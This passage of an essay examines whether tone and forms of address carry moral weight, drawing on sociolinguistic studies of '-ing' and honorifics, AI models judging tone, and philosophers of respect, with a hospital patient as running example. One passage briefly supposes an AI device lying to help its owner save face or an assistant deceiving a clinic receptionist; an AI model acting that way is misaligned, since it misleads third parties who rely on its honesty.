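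Across all eight speakers, listeners rated the speaker as slightly more educated with "-ing" than with "-in'" (3.98 versus 3.81 on a six-point scale). They described the speaker as articulate 27% of the time with "-ing" and 21% with "-in'", and as a redneck 8% of the time with "-ing" and 12% with "-in'". These differences are small, but the change in the recordings was also small.

Other effects depended on the speaker. Listeners were more likely to describe a Californian called Jason as gay when he said "-ing", but the ending had no such effect for any other speaker. In a small pilot study, Southern listeners rated "-in'" as more polite, while other listeners rated "-ing" higher. The main study's results did not vary with the listeners' region, so the pilot is weak evidence of a regional difference.

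The disagreements among listeners matter most for the two patients. Campbell-Kibler (2008), in *I'll be the judge of that*, examines three speakers who divided them:

| Speaker | Description | Chosen with "-in'" | Chosen with "-ing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elizabeth | compassionate | 30.0% | 7.4% |
| Elizabeth | condescending | 17.5% | 0% |
| Valerie | trying to impress | 19.0% | 42.4% |
| Valerie | annoying | 6.9% | 16.6% |
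| Sam | a jock | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| Sam | annoying | 15.2% | 1.7% |

Elizabeth's figures come from two recordings in which she talks about other people, such as families rushing around a theme park. When she used "-in'", more listeners thought she was compassionate, but more also thought she was condescending. Only one listener chose both words, so different listeners were judging the same sounds differently. Listeners also disagreed about Valerie when she used the more standard "-ing". Some thought she was trying to impress her audience and found her annoying, and they tended to rate her intelligence low. Listeners who heard "-ing" and weren't annoyed gave her the highest intelligence ratings.

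Campbell-Kibler found the same pattern in all three cases. Listeners largely agreed on which quality the form suggested, but some thought the speaker had that quality and others thought the speaker was only trying to display it. Trying to be warm can seem condescending, and trying to sound clever can seem pretentious. "I am sorry to tell you" in a clinic's letter can divide patients in the same way. One patient may believe the clinic is sorry, while another may think it is only trying to sound sorry, which may be worse than a plain notice.

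These percentages represent small numbers of listeners. Elizabeth's work out to 12 and 7 of the 40 who heard "-in'", and 2 and 0 of the 27 who heard "-ing". Campbell-Kibler also selected the three cases from a large set of possible comparisons because several results in each pointed the same way. She expects other voices or listeners to produce different patterns. But the listeners' gender, race and region did not explain the disagreements, so even people of similar age and education can interpret the same form in opposite ways.

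### Burnett's model of the listener

Burnett's model explains how this can happen without either listener making a mistake. It uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the outcome depends on what several people choose. The speaker picks a form in order to come across as a certain kind of person, or *persona*, which the model represents as a bundle of qualities. The listener starts with beliefs about which personas are likely, rules out those that conflict with the form's indexical field, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

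P(persona after hearing the form) = P(persona before) / (total P of all personas that fit the form)

To apply this to the clinic, suppose a sender is either respectful or indifferent, and either reserved or familiar. A title points to reserve and a first name to familiarity, and neither points directly to respect. The two patients, Mrs Rao and Mr Byrne, have different experiences of clinics. The probabilities are invented:

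| Kind of sender | Mrs Rao, before | Mrs Rao, after a title | Mr Byrne, before | Mr Byrne, after a title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respectful and reserved | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Respectful and familiar | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Indifferent and reserved | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Indifferent and familiar | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Before opening the message, each patient thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender respects them. The title rules out the two kinds of sender who use first names. For Mrs Rao, that leaves a probability of 0.40 for a formal sender who respects her and 0.10 for one who doesn't, so the chance of respect rises to 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. For Mr Byrne, the corresponding probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30, so the chance falls to 25%. A first name would have lowered Mrs Rao's estimate to 40% and raised Mr Byrne's to about 83%.

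If the clinic asked them to choose between the two messages, Mrs Rao would pick the one that used her title and Mr Byrne the one that used his first name. Their records would show opposite preferences about formality, even though both chose the message that seemed more likely to come from someone who respected them.

Burnett applies the same calculation to an experiment by the linguist Erez Levon on the pitch of British men's voices. Listeners with traditional views about masculinity thought men with raised pitch sounded less competent and less masculine. Other listeners thought they sounded less competent but no less masculine. Burnett reproduces this by giving both groups the same field for raised pitch, which contains only incompetence, but different starting beliefs. If a listener thinks incompetent men are rarely masculine, hearing a man as incompetent makes him seem less masculine too.

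The full model also covers the speaker, who guesses what the listener believes and usually picks the form that makes the desired persona most probable. One of Burnett's examples is Flynn, a non-binary person who took part in a study by Chantal Gratton. Flynn was assigned female at birth and worried that strangers in a public coffee shop would see them as feminine. In the model, Flynn wants to seem competent, casual and masculine, and assumes strangers give this persona a probability of 10%. Saying "-in'" would raise it to 14.3%, and "-ing" to 12.5%. The model predicts Flynn will say "-in'" 79% of the time, and Gratton observed 80%.

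Burnett adjusted one of the model's settings, how consistently speakers pick the better option, to fit the data, and she chose the starting beliefs using Gratton's interviews as a guide. This makes the match weaker evidence for the model. A comparison with a simpler theory is more informative. If "-ing" pointed only to competence and "-in'" only to incompetence, the model would predict that Flynn always says "-ing", whatever the setting. Since Flynn mostly said "-in'", it seems that the field of "-in'" has to include something like casualness.

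### When respect is part of the form's meaning

The links between form and quality discussed so far are associations, which a speaker can reject. A formal person can say "workin'" without misusing English. Honorifics, by contrast, are words or grammatical forms that mark respect by convention. A speaker who sincerely uses one and adds that they have no respect for the person contradicts the honorific's meaning, though not the facts stated in the sentence.

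The linguist Christopher Potts treated this kind of meaning as separate from the facts a sentence states, much as Frege did with colouring. In Japanese, a speaker can put the verb in "The professor laughed" into a form that honours the professor. Negating the sentence denies the laughter but keeps the respect. Potts represented feelings toward a person as a range on a scale from −1 to 1. A hostile word such as "damn" moves the range down, and an honorific moves it up.

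In Elin McCready's theory of honorifics, each form instead fits a range of formality, and a speaker who uses it conveys that the situation falls within that range. This helps explain how a form can be too respectful. If Mrs Rao's sister used an honorific suited to a ceremony, it would still mark respect by convention, but it would also imply that the two of them were on formal terms.

Korean speakers have to choose a level of speech in almost every full sentence. "It's raining" can be *biga wa* (the *hae* level, for friends and children), *biga wayo* (*haeyo*, polite and everyday) or *biga omnida* (*hapsyo*, formal and deferential). Like the Japanese endings of "Today is Saturday", each form conveys something about the relationship between speaker and listener.

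*LoCar* (Jeong, Park et al., 2026) tested whether AI assistants for Korean cars could keep to one of these levels, since car makers consider the wrong level a serious flaw. Current models did not do so reliably. Models acting as judges also had trouble telling *haeyo* from *hapsyo*. Adding a simple check of the sentence endings raised their agreement with human judges on speech levels from 0.69 to 0.94.

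A computer can identify Korean speech levels well because they are part of the grammar, marked by verb endings. But it can't tell from the ending how the listener will take the sentence. The formal level, *hapsyo*, is ordinary in a news broadcast, but a husband who suddenly used it with his wife might sound cold or as if he were joking.

### Who gets the honorific in Hindi and Bengali

Korean speech levels concern the person being spoken to. Hindi and Bengali also have honorific pronouns and verb forms for the person being spoken about. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is either *ve chikitsak hain*, with respect, or *vah chikitsak hai*, without it. A biographer writing in Hindi therefore has to decide whether to use the respectful form for the subject.

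*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied honorifics in the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles about people, gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o labelled the honorifics and the characteristics of each subject. The researchers expected similar honorific use in both editions because Wikipedia asks for a formal tone in each, but 86.6% of the Bengali articles used honorifics, compared with 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

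The researchers then estimated how each characteristic affected the choice when they took the others into account. Positive numbers mean that an honorific was more likely:

| Subject of the article | Bengali | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Infamous | −0.65 | −0.81 |
| Over 60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Under 18 | −0.61 | −0.84 |
| Male | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Female | 0.23 | −0.34 |
| From the language's own culture | 0.13 | 0.05 |
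| From another culture | −0.17 | −0.39 |

Reginald Dyer, the British officer responsible for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and Lord Lytton, a British viceroy, get no honorific. Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize at 17, gets one in Bengali but not in Hindi.

The gap between men and women is much wider in Hindi than in Bengali. The paper's ratios of honorific to non-honorific forms imply that about 82% of men and 68% of women get the respectful form in the Hindi articles, compared with 88% and 85% in the Bengali ones. Labelling errors could matter for the small Bengali gap, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 85% of the Bengali articles checked, compared with 93% of the Hindi ones.

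The pattern is informative because the form's conventional meaning stays the same throughout. If Hindi honorifics conveyed nothing, it wouldn't matter that women receive fewer of them. But omitting an honorific isn't always an insult. Editors may leave it out for a foreigner because they think the custom doesn't apply, and for a child because nobody expects it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had six language models write short biographical paragraphs from lists of characteristics, or write them in English and translate them. The models used more honorifics than Wikipedia in some tasks and fewer in others, and GPT-4o made weaker distinctions by fame, age and gender when it wrote without a name. The paper's comparison with the models swaps the Wikipedia totals for the two languages, so it is hard to tell which language the models handled better. The ratios for men and women fit the original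 order, with Bengali higher.

In a small follow-up, native speakers disagreed about which form they would use for the same subject. Even when grammar fixes what a form means, people can differ on who should get it.

### Typos, respellings and the judgments of AI models

Written English has few honorifics, but small changes in spelling also have social meaning. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed 217 British people pairs of short tweets from a set of 70. The tweets in each pair differed in the spelling of one word, as in "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". Participants rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, both from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age.

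Standard spelling averaged 66 for formality and 75 for carefulness, compared with 22 and 33 for nonstandard spelling. Participants guessed that writers who used standard spelling were 33 years old and that those who used nonstandard spelling were 22. These gaps may be larger than in ordinary reading, because the researchers underlined the words and told participants that the study was about spelling.

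The kind of misspelling also mattered. Replacing letters with a number, as in "2morrow", lowered formality by 56 points and carefulness by 34. Swapping two letters, as in "certianly", lowered formality by 30 points and carefulness by 50. People seem to treat the first as a choice and the second as a slip. In a message from the clinic, "2morrow" might suggest that the sender was being chummy, while "certianly" might suggest that nobody had bothered to check the message. As with the Oakland officers, measuring formality alone would miss this difference.

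Nguyen and Rosseel gave the same task to 12 language models. GPT-5's average ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, but a program that gave every standard tweet 99 or 100 and every nonstandard one 0 or 1 reached 0.72, so a high correlation here is weak evidence that a model has learned the social meaning of spelling. A better test is how well a model predicts the amount each particular respelling changes people's impressions. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest correlation of the models, 0.58, while GPT-5's was 0.52 and the simple program's was about zero.

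GPT-5 also rated deliberate respellings more harshly than people did. Replacing letters with numbers lowered its carefulness ratings by 62 points, compared with 34 for the human participants. Almost all the models linked formality and carefulness more closely than people did.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. For formality, the spread (standard deviation) was 17.4 points among people and 6.7 across repeated answers from GPT-5. Some of this difference is expected, since 20 answers from one model should vary less than answers from 20 people. But the models were also poor at identifying which tweets people would disagree about. This is a problem for researchers who use a model to label tone, as LMArena did with Gemini. The model's label may be close to the average reaction without showing that some readers will find a reply respectful and others will find it cold.

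### Labelling a form or what it conveys

Tone is worth taking seriously even though its meaning shifts, because a form still has a meaning each time someone uses it. Changing a few word endings made Elizabeth sound more compassionate to some listeners and more condescending to others, which would not have happened if the endings conveyed nothing. But the shifts do rule out permanent labels, such as "respectful" for titles or "warm" for first names.

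The label researchers choose can change what they conclude about a person. Suppose Mrs Rao compares six pairs of messages, each with one version that uses her title and one that uses her first name. Three pairs come from a clinic she has never visited, and she picks the title each time. The other three come from a nurse who has cared for her every week for two years, and she picks "Anita" each time, because a title from the nurse would feel like a rebuff.

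She chose the formal version three times out of six, so her choices would cancel out in a regression with a single term for formality, and she would seem not to care how people address her. But she chose the version that suited the relationship all six times, which a researcher would see by labeling the messages that way. The Deep Value Benchmark's raters couldn't judge whether a message suited the relationship because they were given no sender or occasion. EVALUESTEER's label "cold / formal" doesn't distinguish formality that suits the relationship from formality that doesn't.

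Labels for tone can still be useful if researchers limit them to a particular setting and group of people. The Oakland raters largely agreed on which of the police officers' remarks were respectful, and few patients anywhere would feel respected by "as you'd know if you had read the leaflet". For a title or a first name, the label depends on who sent the message and what the recipient expects from that sender, which raters can't tell from the wording alone.

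## Whether wording alone can wrong someone

Everyone who reads a message can find it disrespectful without the message wronging anybody, just as everyone can find a tie ugly. So the Oakland raters' agreement about tone doesn't settle whether tone matters morally. Comparing the hospital's two models is a better test. Both give the patient the right advice about her blood test, but one adds "as you'd know if you had read the leaflet". If that reply wrongs her, it must be because of the wording, since nothing else differs.

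Philosophers who write about respect and manners have supplied the parts of an argument that wording can do this:

1. We owe people acknowledgement of their standing as persons.
2. To acknowledge someone, we need forms that the other person will recognise.
3. Tone and forms of address are among those forms.
4. So a choice of tone or address can give or withhold respect that we owe.
5. So a person can prefer a tone for a moral reason.

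The conclusion is modest. It leaves room for people who like "Mrs Rao" only because they are used to it.

### What we owe people

"Respect" often means esteem, which a clinic doesn't owe to every patient. In a 1977 article, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished esteem from a kind of respect we do owe to everyone. Lingle's *Rethinking Respect* explains the first kind, appraisal respect, as a positive view of a person or their character, which people can deserve more or less of. The second, recognition respect, is a disposition to give something its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. We can respect a friend's decision in this sense while thinking it foolish. A receptionist who finds Mrs Rao tiresome still owes her recognition respect.

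It isn't obvious that wording affects whether someone's interests get proper weight. A clinic gives Mrs Rao's interests proper weight if it cancels her appointment only for a good reason, tells her early and offers another date. It could do all of that and still write "Hey Anita, Tuesday's off. Thursday at 10?"

Darwall's later work, *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, comes closer to the way people speak to each other. It connects respect for persons with the authority to make claims on one another, and with being answerable to the person who makes the claim. A patient who asks a hospital about her own blood test is making such a claim. The remark about the leaflet answers her question but implies that she had no business asking it.

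Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that respecting people requires good manners as well as the right decisions. She holds that we acknowledge people indirectly when we let their interests and goals limit what we do. To acknowledge them directly, we have to let them know that we consider them worthy of this, which takes courtesy. She imagines a community in which everyone leaves everyone else free to choose and act, and nobody fears interference. One member could still examine his fingernails whenever another tried to talk to him. This wouldn't obstruct any of her plans, but Buss thinks it would be disrespectful because it implies that her feelings and point of view don't matter.

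She finds the same thing in cases that have nothing to do with morality. Suppose a researcher carefully reads all of an expert's papers but rolls his eyes and interrupts whenever the expert explains something. He has relied on her expertise without properly acknowledging it.

Buss admits that she can't prove respect requires courtesy, and a sceptic could say that the man with the fingernails is merely unpleasant. Kant, whose moral theory she draws on, supports her only in part. In passages she quotes, he calls it a severe violation of duty to ridicule people in order to deprive them of respect, but he also denies that he has to show other people positive reverence. That suggests a weaker premise, that we owe it to people not to express contempt for them, whether or not we owe them marks of respect. On this premise, the remark about the leaflet is wrong, but there is much less reason to object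 when a sender leaves out Mrs Rao's title, since that usually doesn't express contempt.

Omitting a mark of respect comes closer to expressing contempt when people expect the mark. Buss observes that manners leave less room for "neutral" behaviour than other moral rules do. Almost anything we do in a day complies with the rule against killing, but there are only a few acceptable ways to greet a person we have just met, and silence isn't one of them. If the clinic used titles for every patient except Mrs Rao, omitting hers would be a slight even if the letter contained no rude words.

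### Why the forms have to be shared

Buss considers whether people could acknowledge each other directly without being polite, for example by saying "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect" at dinner. She replies that if they did this regularly, the phrase would be their version of "please". Any gesture that succeeded in acknowledging someone would count as politeness. This makes her claim that only politeness can acknowledge people directly hard to refute, but also partly a matter of definition. The substantive point is that the gesture has to mean something to the person who receives it.

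*The Virtue of Civility* (Calhoun, 2000) bases its account of civility on that point. According to Love (2017), the account holds that civility consists in displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness to others in a common language, so having the attitude isn't enough. A clinic manager might sincerely respect patients and believe that first names put them at ease, while Mrs Rao takes "Hey Anita" as a sign that the clinic thinks little of her. The manager's respect doesn't correct that impression, because the greeting doesn't convey it in terms she recognizes.

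Buss doesn't treat every mistake in manners as a serious moral failure, but she thinks people should have a troubled conscience if they made the mistake because they didn't care how they came across. On this view, the manager's first "Anita" may be an innocent mistake. If Mrs Rao then asks the clinic to use her title, continuing to write "Anita" means refusing her request. So one message can wrong her when another that differs only in wording does not, but to judge whether it does, we also need to know what the sender knew or could easily have asked.

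Love objects that Calhoun's account leaves civility without moral significance. Calhoun herself asks how civility can be a moral virtue when social norms govern it so thoroughly, since the norms also determine which people and opinions get a civil response. Powerful people can exploit this by calling their critics uncivil. Love proposes instead that we are civil when we respect people's intrinsic worth while disputing their ideas. This gives civility a firmer moral basis, but it covers only disagreements, not cases such as a clinic canceling an appointment. Those cases still seem to need a shared language of respect, even if people sometimes use it badly.

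### Are manners merely conventional?

In 1972, Philippa Foot compared morality to etiquette, mainly to challenge Kant's view that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to people whatever they want. A hypothetical requirement, such as "leave early if you want a seat", applies only to those with the relevant aim. Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette are categorical too, in that a guest who doesn't care about thank-you letters still ought to write one, according to etiquette. Yet few people think the rule by itself gives the guest a reason to write. Foot concluded that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette.

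Hauptli writes in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* (2013) that Foot attributed morality's apparently superior force to the way people teach it. Foot later rejected the comparison between morality and etiquette, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021).

The psychologist Elliot Turiel drew a sharper line between moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, and conventions such as manners, which depend on what a group or its authorities have agreed. Researchers test the difference by asking whether an act would be all right if the rules allowed it. Children typically say that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that calling a teacher by first name would be fine. Forms of address are therefore a textbook example of a convention.

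Both comparisons are right that the form is conventional. Nothing in the sound of "Mrs" makes it suitable for showing respect, and another society could use a different word or none. But a conventional form can serve a duty that isn't conventional. Whether a country drives on the left or the right is arbitrary, yet a driver who ignores the local rule endangers people. Buss takes a similar example from the philosopher David Hume. In Hume's time, a Spanish host left the house before his guest to show that the guest was now its master, while hosts elsewhere went out last. Both customs expressed deference to the guest.

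Turiel's test can also produce different results for the same act, depending on how we describe it. Most people will probably say that a nurse may call a patient "Anita" if the clinic's rules allow it, but that she may not humiliate a patient even if the rules allow it. If the patient has already objected to "Anita", calling her that could also be humiliating her.

Buss adds that good manners sometimes require people to break their own rules. If a host knows that a shy stranger will find his group's elaborate courtesies intimidating, he may be rude to insist on them. This makes sense if the purpose of manners is to convey respect, not just to follow a code. Buss also quotes a more general rule from the etiquette writer Judith Martin, known as Miss Manners, which is to "address people as they wish to be addressed". The CQC's guidance for English clinics follows the same principle. A clinic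 that applied it would address Mrs Rao by her title and surname and Mr Byrne by his first name, as each prefers, and would treat both with equal respect.

Buss limits this defence to courtesy and leaves out other rules of etiquette, such as where to put the fork. Rules of courtesy can also be overridden, so we may shout at someone to get them out of the path of a car. Buss thinks such cases are ordinary conflicts between duties, and that courtesy can outweigh other duties too, so that we should sometimes break a promise to avoid hurting someone's feelings.

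### Degrading forms of address and slurs

Buss thinks we can criticise a code of manners for being bad manners, which we couldn't do if manners were only convention. She describes a traditional Indian code that required people whom higher castes called Untouchables to refer to their own children as "calves". When speaking to Brahmins, they had to replace "I" with a phrase such as "Your humble dog". The phrase and the pronoun refer to the same speaker, so a request for water has the same practical content with either, but using the phrase requires the speaker to deny his own dignity. A person who used it was following the code, so the wrong can't consist in breaking a convention.

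Buss thinks a code of manners can be hierarchical, for example by requiring us to address doctors more formally than friends, as long as it lets everyone treat everyone else with respect. Her readers disagree about intermediate cases, such as a rule that men must hold doors for women. Some think the gesture itself expresses the belief that women are inferior, while others think the gesture is respectful and only the system around it is unjust.

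Slurs test the argument differently. Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Suppose a receptionist tells a colleague, within the patient's hearing, "There's a Boche at the desk" instead of "There's a German at the desk". On Frege's view, the two sentences express the same thought, so the insult belongs to the colouring. Even if the receptionist then books the patient's appointment efficiently, few people would say she had done nothing wrong.

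Philosophers disagree about how slurs work, and this affects how much the example supports. Christopher Hom argues that a slur's meaning includes a false and derogatory claim about the group. If so, the two sentences about the patient differ in content, and the example doesn't show that colouring can wrong someone. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, which makes the wrong depend on a convention. That is compatible with the reply to Foot, since using a word in defiance of the people it targets can show that the speaker thinks their objections don't count. Both accounts allow that a speaker can wrong someone by choosing one word over another for the same group.

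A slur conveys contempt almost wherever an outsider uses it, whereas "Anita" can come from a friend, a nurse or a careless clinic, so conclusions about slurs don't automatically apply to first names. Still, a first name can also convey contempt when speakers use it to mark a whole group as inferior, as white people once did in the American South. In 1963, an Alabama judge held Mary Hamilton, a Black civil rights worker, in contempt of court because she insisted on "Miss Hamilton" and refused to answer a prosecutor who called her "Mary". The US Supreme Court overturned the judgment the following year. The dispute was only about the name, since the prosecutor's questions would have been the same either way, and it would be hard to explain her refusal as a matter of taste.

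### Courtesy without sincerity

People can be polite without meaning what they say. A receptionist may write "I am sorry to tell you" to forty patients without feeling any regret, and Miss Manners says that manners concern appearances. If anyone can use polite wording without the attitude it expresses, the wording may seem to have no moral value.

Buss answers that we call such people hypocrites, and that this criticism makes sense only if their words conveyed respect. Similarly, a lie depends on the listener taking the statement at its usual meaning, so lying doesn't show that statements are meaningless.

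Courteous wording is weak evidence of what a speaker feels, because it can be insincere. Insincerity can also cancel the value of courtesy. Suppose a clinic keeps cancelling Mrs Rao's appointments to make room for richer patients, and apologises warmly each time. Once she finds out why, its apologies no longer acknowledge her at all. Buss thinks that in such cases we can acknowledge someone only through how we act. A clinic that has to economise should therefore cut the apologies before the appointments.

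Mrs Rao's preference for her title can be moral even though she wants something for herself. People who want the wages they have earned also want something for themselves, and they can still have a complaint of justice if their employer doesn't pay. Whether her preference is moral depends on her reason for it. Her reason is moral if she wants her title because she thinks strangers owe it to each other, but not if she wants it because it makes her sound grander than her neighbours.

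### What people call immoral

The argument so far concerns what people owe each other, which is a separate question from whether they see manners as moral. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) studied the second question in three steps. The first step asked about 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…", which produced 1,259 usable examples. Killing was among the ten most common categories in Vancouver and Melbourne, but almost nobody in China mentioned it. Littering and spitting in the street topped the list in Shanghai.

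The researchers then asked 480 other students to label 26 of the most common behaviours as "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table shows the percentage who chose "immoral". The Western group combines Canadians and Australians.

| Behaviour | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83% | 72% | 56% |
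| Being disrespectful to your parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Swearing and cursing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Spitting on the public street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Being inconsiderate of others' feelings | 26% | 29% | 33% |

The other 58% of the Beijing students all called killing wrong but rejected the word "immoral", perhaps because they saw it as a matter for the criminal law.

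In the last study, 443 American and Chinese participants also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was, on six-point scales. Americans rated the behaviours they called immoral 1.65 points higher on harm than those they called merely wrong, and 0.69 points higher on incivility. For Chinese participants, the gap was larger for incivility (0.84) than for harm (0.36). The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful (a correlation of 0.80), so they seem to differ in what they count as immoral. Buchtel and colleagues relate this to the Confucian tradition, in which people develop good character partly through courteous behaviour.

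Translation could explain some of the difference. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, doubt that the Chinese term in the study, *bu daode*, means the same as "immoral". They asked 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list behaviours that were either immoral or uncultured. Seven of the ten most common Chinese answers appeared on both lists, including being loud, littering and spitting. Only one of the ten most common American answers, stealing, appeared on both. Dranseika and colleagues also tried two other Chinese terms, for "unethical" and "unlawful", and concluded that neither adequately translates "immoral".

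The Hong Kong results suggest that translation isn't the whole explanation, because those students answered in Chinese, with the same term, and still fell between the other two groups on most of the behaviours in the table. But if Chinese has no exact equivalent of "immoral", that is also a problem for Turiel, because a division between morality and convention is unlikely to be universal if a major language doesn't clearly mark it.

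The Western answers are more relevant to the Deep Value Benchmark, whose raters all lived in the United States. The most common answer among Western students was that public swearing and inconsiderateness were wrong, though few called either immoral. The benchmark's scale ran from deep values to shallow preferences, with no place for conduct that is wrong but not serious enough to call immoral. Some raters may have put formal titles on the shallow side because the matter seemed minor, even if they didn't think it morally neutral. However, none of the 26 behaviours the students classed concerned titles or first names, so we can't tell how they would have classed those.

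### Fairness at work

People also describe manner as fair or unfair. Workplace psychologists distinguish the fairness of a decision from how fairly a manager treats people while carrying it out, which they call interpersonal justice. A widely used questionnaire that Jason Colquitt published in 2001 measures it with four questions about whether the manager treated you politely, with dignity and with respect, and refrained from improper remarks.

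Jerald Greenberg's 1990 field study suggests that this kind of treatment affects behaviour. A manufacturer cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two plants and left them unchanged at a third. Management explained the cut thoroughly and with evident regret at one of the two plants, but briefly and with little regret at the other. Employee theft rose at both plants during the cut, but more at the plant with the brief explanation.

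That study covered only three plants, and the better explanation also contained more information. Greenberg separated the effects of information and sensitivity in a 1993 laboratory experiment. He paid students less than he had promised, varied both the information in the explanation and how sensitively the experimenter gave it, and let the students take their payment unobserved. Students stole less when the explanation was sensitive, and also when it contained better information.

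Resentment at a curt manager could explain these thefts even if the manager had wronged nobody. Colquitt's questionnaire is built on the assumption that politeness is a kind of justice, so its results can't show that the assumption is true. The research does show that manner can change how people react to a loss of the same size, which counts against the idea that manner is just decoration. The clinic's message to Mrs Rao is a small example of this situation, because she loses her appointment whichever version it sends.

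### Can a machine respect anyone?

The speakers in these philosophical arguments are people, but the replies in preference data come mostly from AI models. If current models have no attitudes, and recognition respect is a disposition to give a person proper weight, then a model can neither respect a patient nor withhold respect from her. A patient who takes offence at the remark about the leaflet would then have misunderstood what she is dealing with, and her preference for the courteous model would only be about what she finds more pleasant to use.

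This objection depends on what respect is, which philosophers haven't settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists behaviour, treatment, attitude and feeling among the many answers they have given. Lingle argues that respectful treatment is purely a matter of behaviour. Just as we can treat someone with love without loving them, we can treat someone with respect by acting as we would if we respected them. Other philosophers reply that treatment isn't respectful unless it comes from a suitable attitude.

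Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018), in *Respectful Things*, make a similar distinction for smart devices in the home. They accept that a device may be unable to have respect for its user and may only show it, through instructions that people gave it. But they see no functional difference between how such a device behaves and how something that does have respect behaves, and they think designers should aim for respectful behaviour.

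These arguments make clear what "a respectful reply" can mean, namely one that a respectful person would have written. They don't establish that a disrespectful reply from a machine wrongs anybody, and Lingle's account of what follows an act of disrespect helps explain why. The injured person can blame the offender and expect an apology that shows some understanding of her objection. A model can produce the words of an apology, but if it has no attitudes, it can't regret anything or see the matter from her side. Darwall also ties respect to being answerable, so the patient can have a complaint only if there is someone she can address it to.

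Even if a model has no attitudes, there is usually an organisation behind it that does. People would still blame a hospital for an insulting letter, though a letter has no attitudes either. A hospital that uses a model chooses it, writes its instructions and decides what to do about complaints. If it keeps a model that scolds patients because that model is slightly cheaper, patients can fairly conclude that the hospital doesn't much mind how they are spoken to.

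This reply is weaker when nobody chose the tone. A single rude answer may result from a quirk the hospital could not have foreseen. The hospital should still apologise and fix the fault, but it hasn't expressed contempt for anyone. Van Kleek and colleagues point to a further difficulty, that the maker's responsibility shrinks as a device learns from its owner, and if makers and owners share the blame, no one may be held responsible. The reply therefore works for tones that an organisation selected or could reasonably have corrected, which covers most persistent patterns in a deployed model's tone.

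Someone may feel humiliated by a machine even if no person intended it. Buss, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, notes that people who doubt that others respect them tend to doubt that their own plans are worth pursuing. A frail patient could similarly lose confidence if a hospital's software told her every day that she should have known better. Van Kleek and colleagues mention evidence that people react socially to machines, rating a machine more politely when that machine asks for the rating than when a person or another machine does.

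But hurt feelings don't prove disrespect. Buss points out that a Brahmin would have been deeply offended if an Untouchable had refused to follow the caste code, but would have had no just complaint. The harm that demeaning wording does to users is a reason to avoid it, but a different reason from the one in the argument about respect. It also depends on the user, since a programmer who laughs at a rude error message hasn't been harmed. A preference based on harm can still be moral, and in the Deep Value Benchmark's terms it would come under non-maleficence or benevolence.

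AI agents increasingly write to other people on a user's behalf. Suppose Mrs Rao has an assistant that contacts the clinic for her, and she wants it to call the receptionist "Ms Clarke" and thank her. The objection that a machine has no attitudes to express has little force here, because Mrs Rao has attitudes and the assistant conveys them, as a human secretary would. She also can't be suspected of only wanting to be flattered, since the courtesy goes to someone else.

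Van Kleek and colleagues describe devices that affect people other than their owners, such as visitors, flatmates and a landlord's tenants. Their examples also show where loyalty to the user can conflict with respect for others. A device might ignore a flatmate's request to turn the music down, or lie to help its owner save face. An assistant that speaks courteously to Ms Clarke while deceiving her about Mrs Rao's symptoms would not be respecting her.

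This case matters for preference data because a user who prefers an agent that uses formal titles may be thinking of the people it will write to. Similarly, an annotator who wouldn't mind being scolded can still mark a scolding reply as worse for the sake of others, since developers may use that judgment to train a model that will talk to many thousands of strangers.

The machine objection is still mostly convincing when someone sets a model's tone herself and talks to it alone. If she tells it to be curt because she finds courtesy tedious, nobody has slighted her, and switching it back to "please" and "thank you" later may be only a matter of comfort.

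## When a preference for a tone reflects prejudice or flattery

A preference about how people should treat each other can still be a bad one. Nobody should have satisfied the Brahmins' preference for being addressed with "Your humble dog". Preference data may contain milder versions of this. People may prefer "professional" wording because they look down on those who talk differently, or warm wording mainly because they want to hear that they are right. If such choices are common, a developer who follows people's preferences about tone will train models to be snobbish or to flatter. That is a reason to disregard tone, whatever it conveys.

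### "Professional" language and the people who speak otherwise

Suppose two receptionists write to Mrs Rao. One writes, "Mrs Rao, I'm sorry, your appointment on Tuesday has been cancelled." The other writes the same message but leaves out "has" ("your appointment on Tuesday been cancelled"), as speakers of African American English often do. Both use her title and apologise, so they treat her in the same way. An annotator who prefers the first message because it sounds more professional is judging the writer rather than how the writer treats Mrs Rao.

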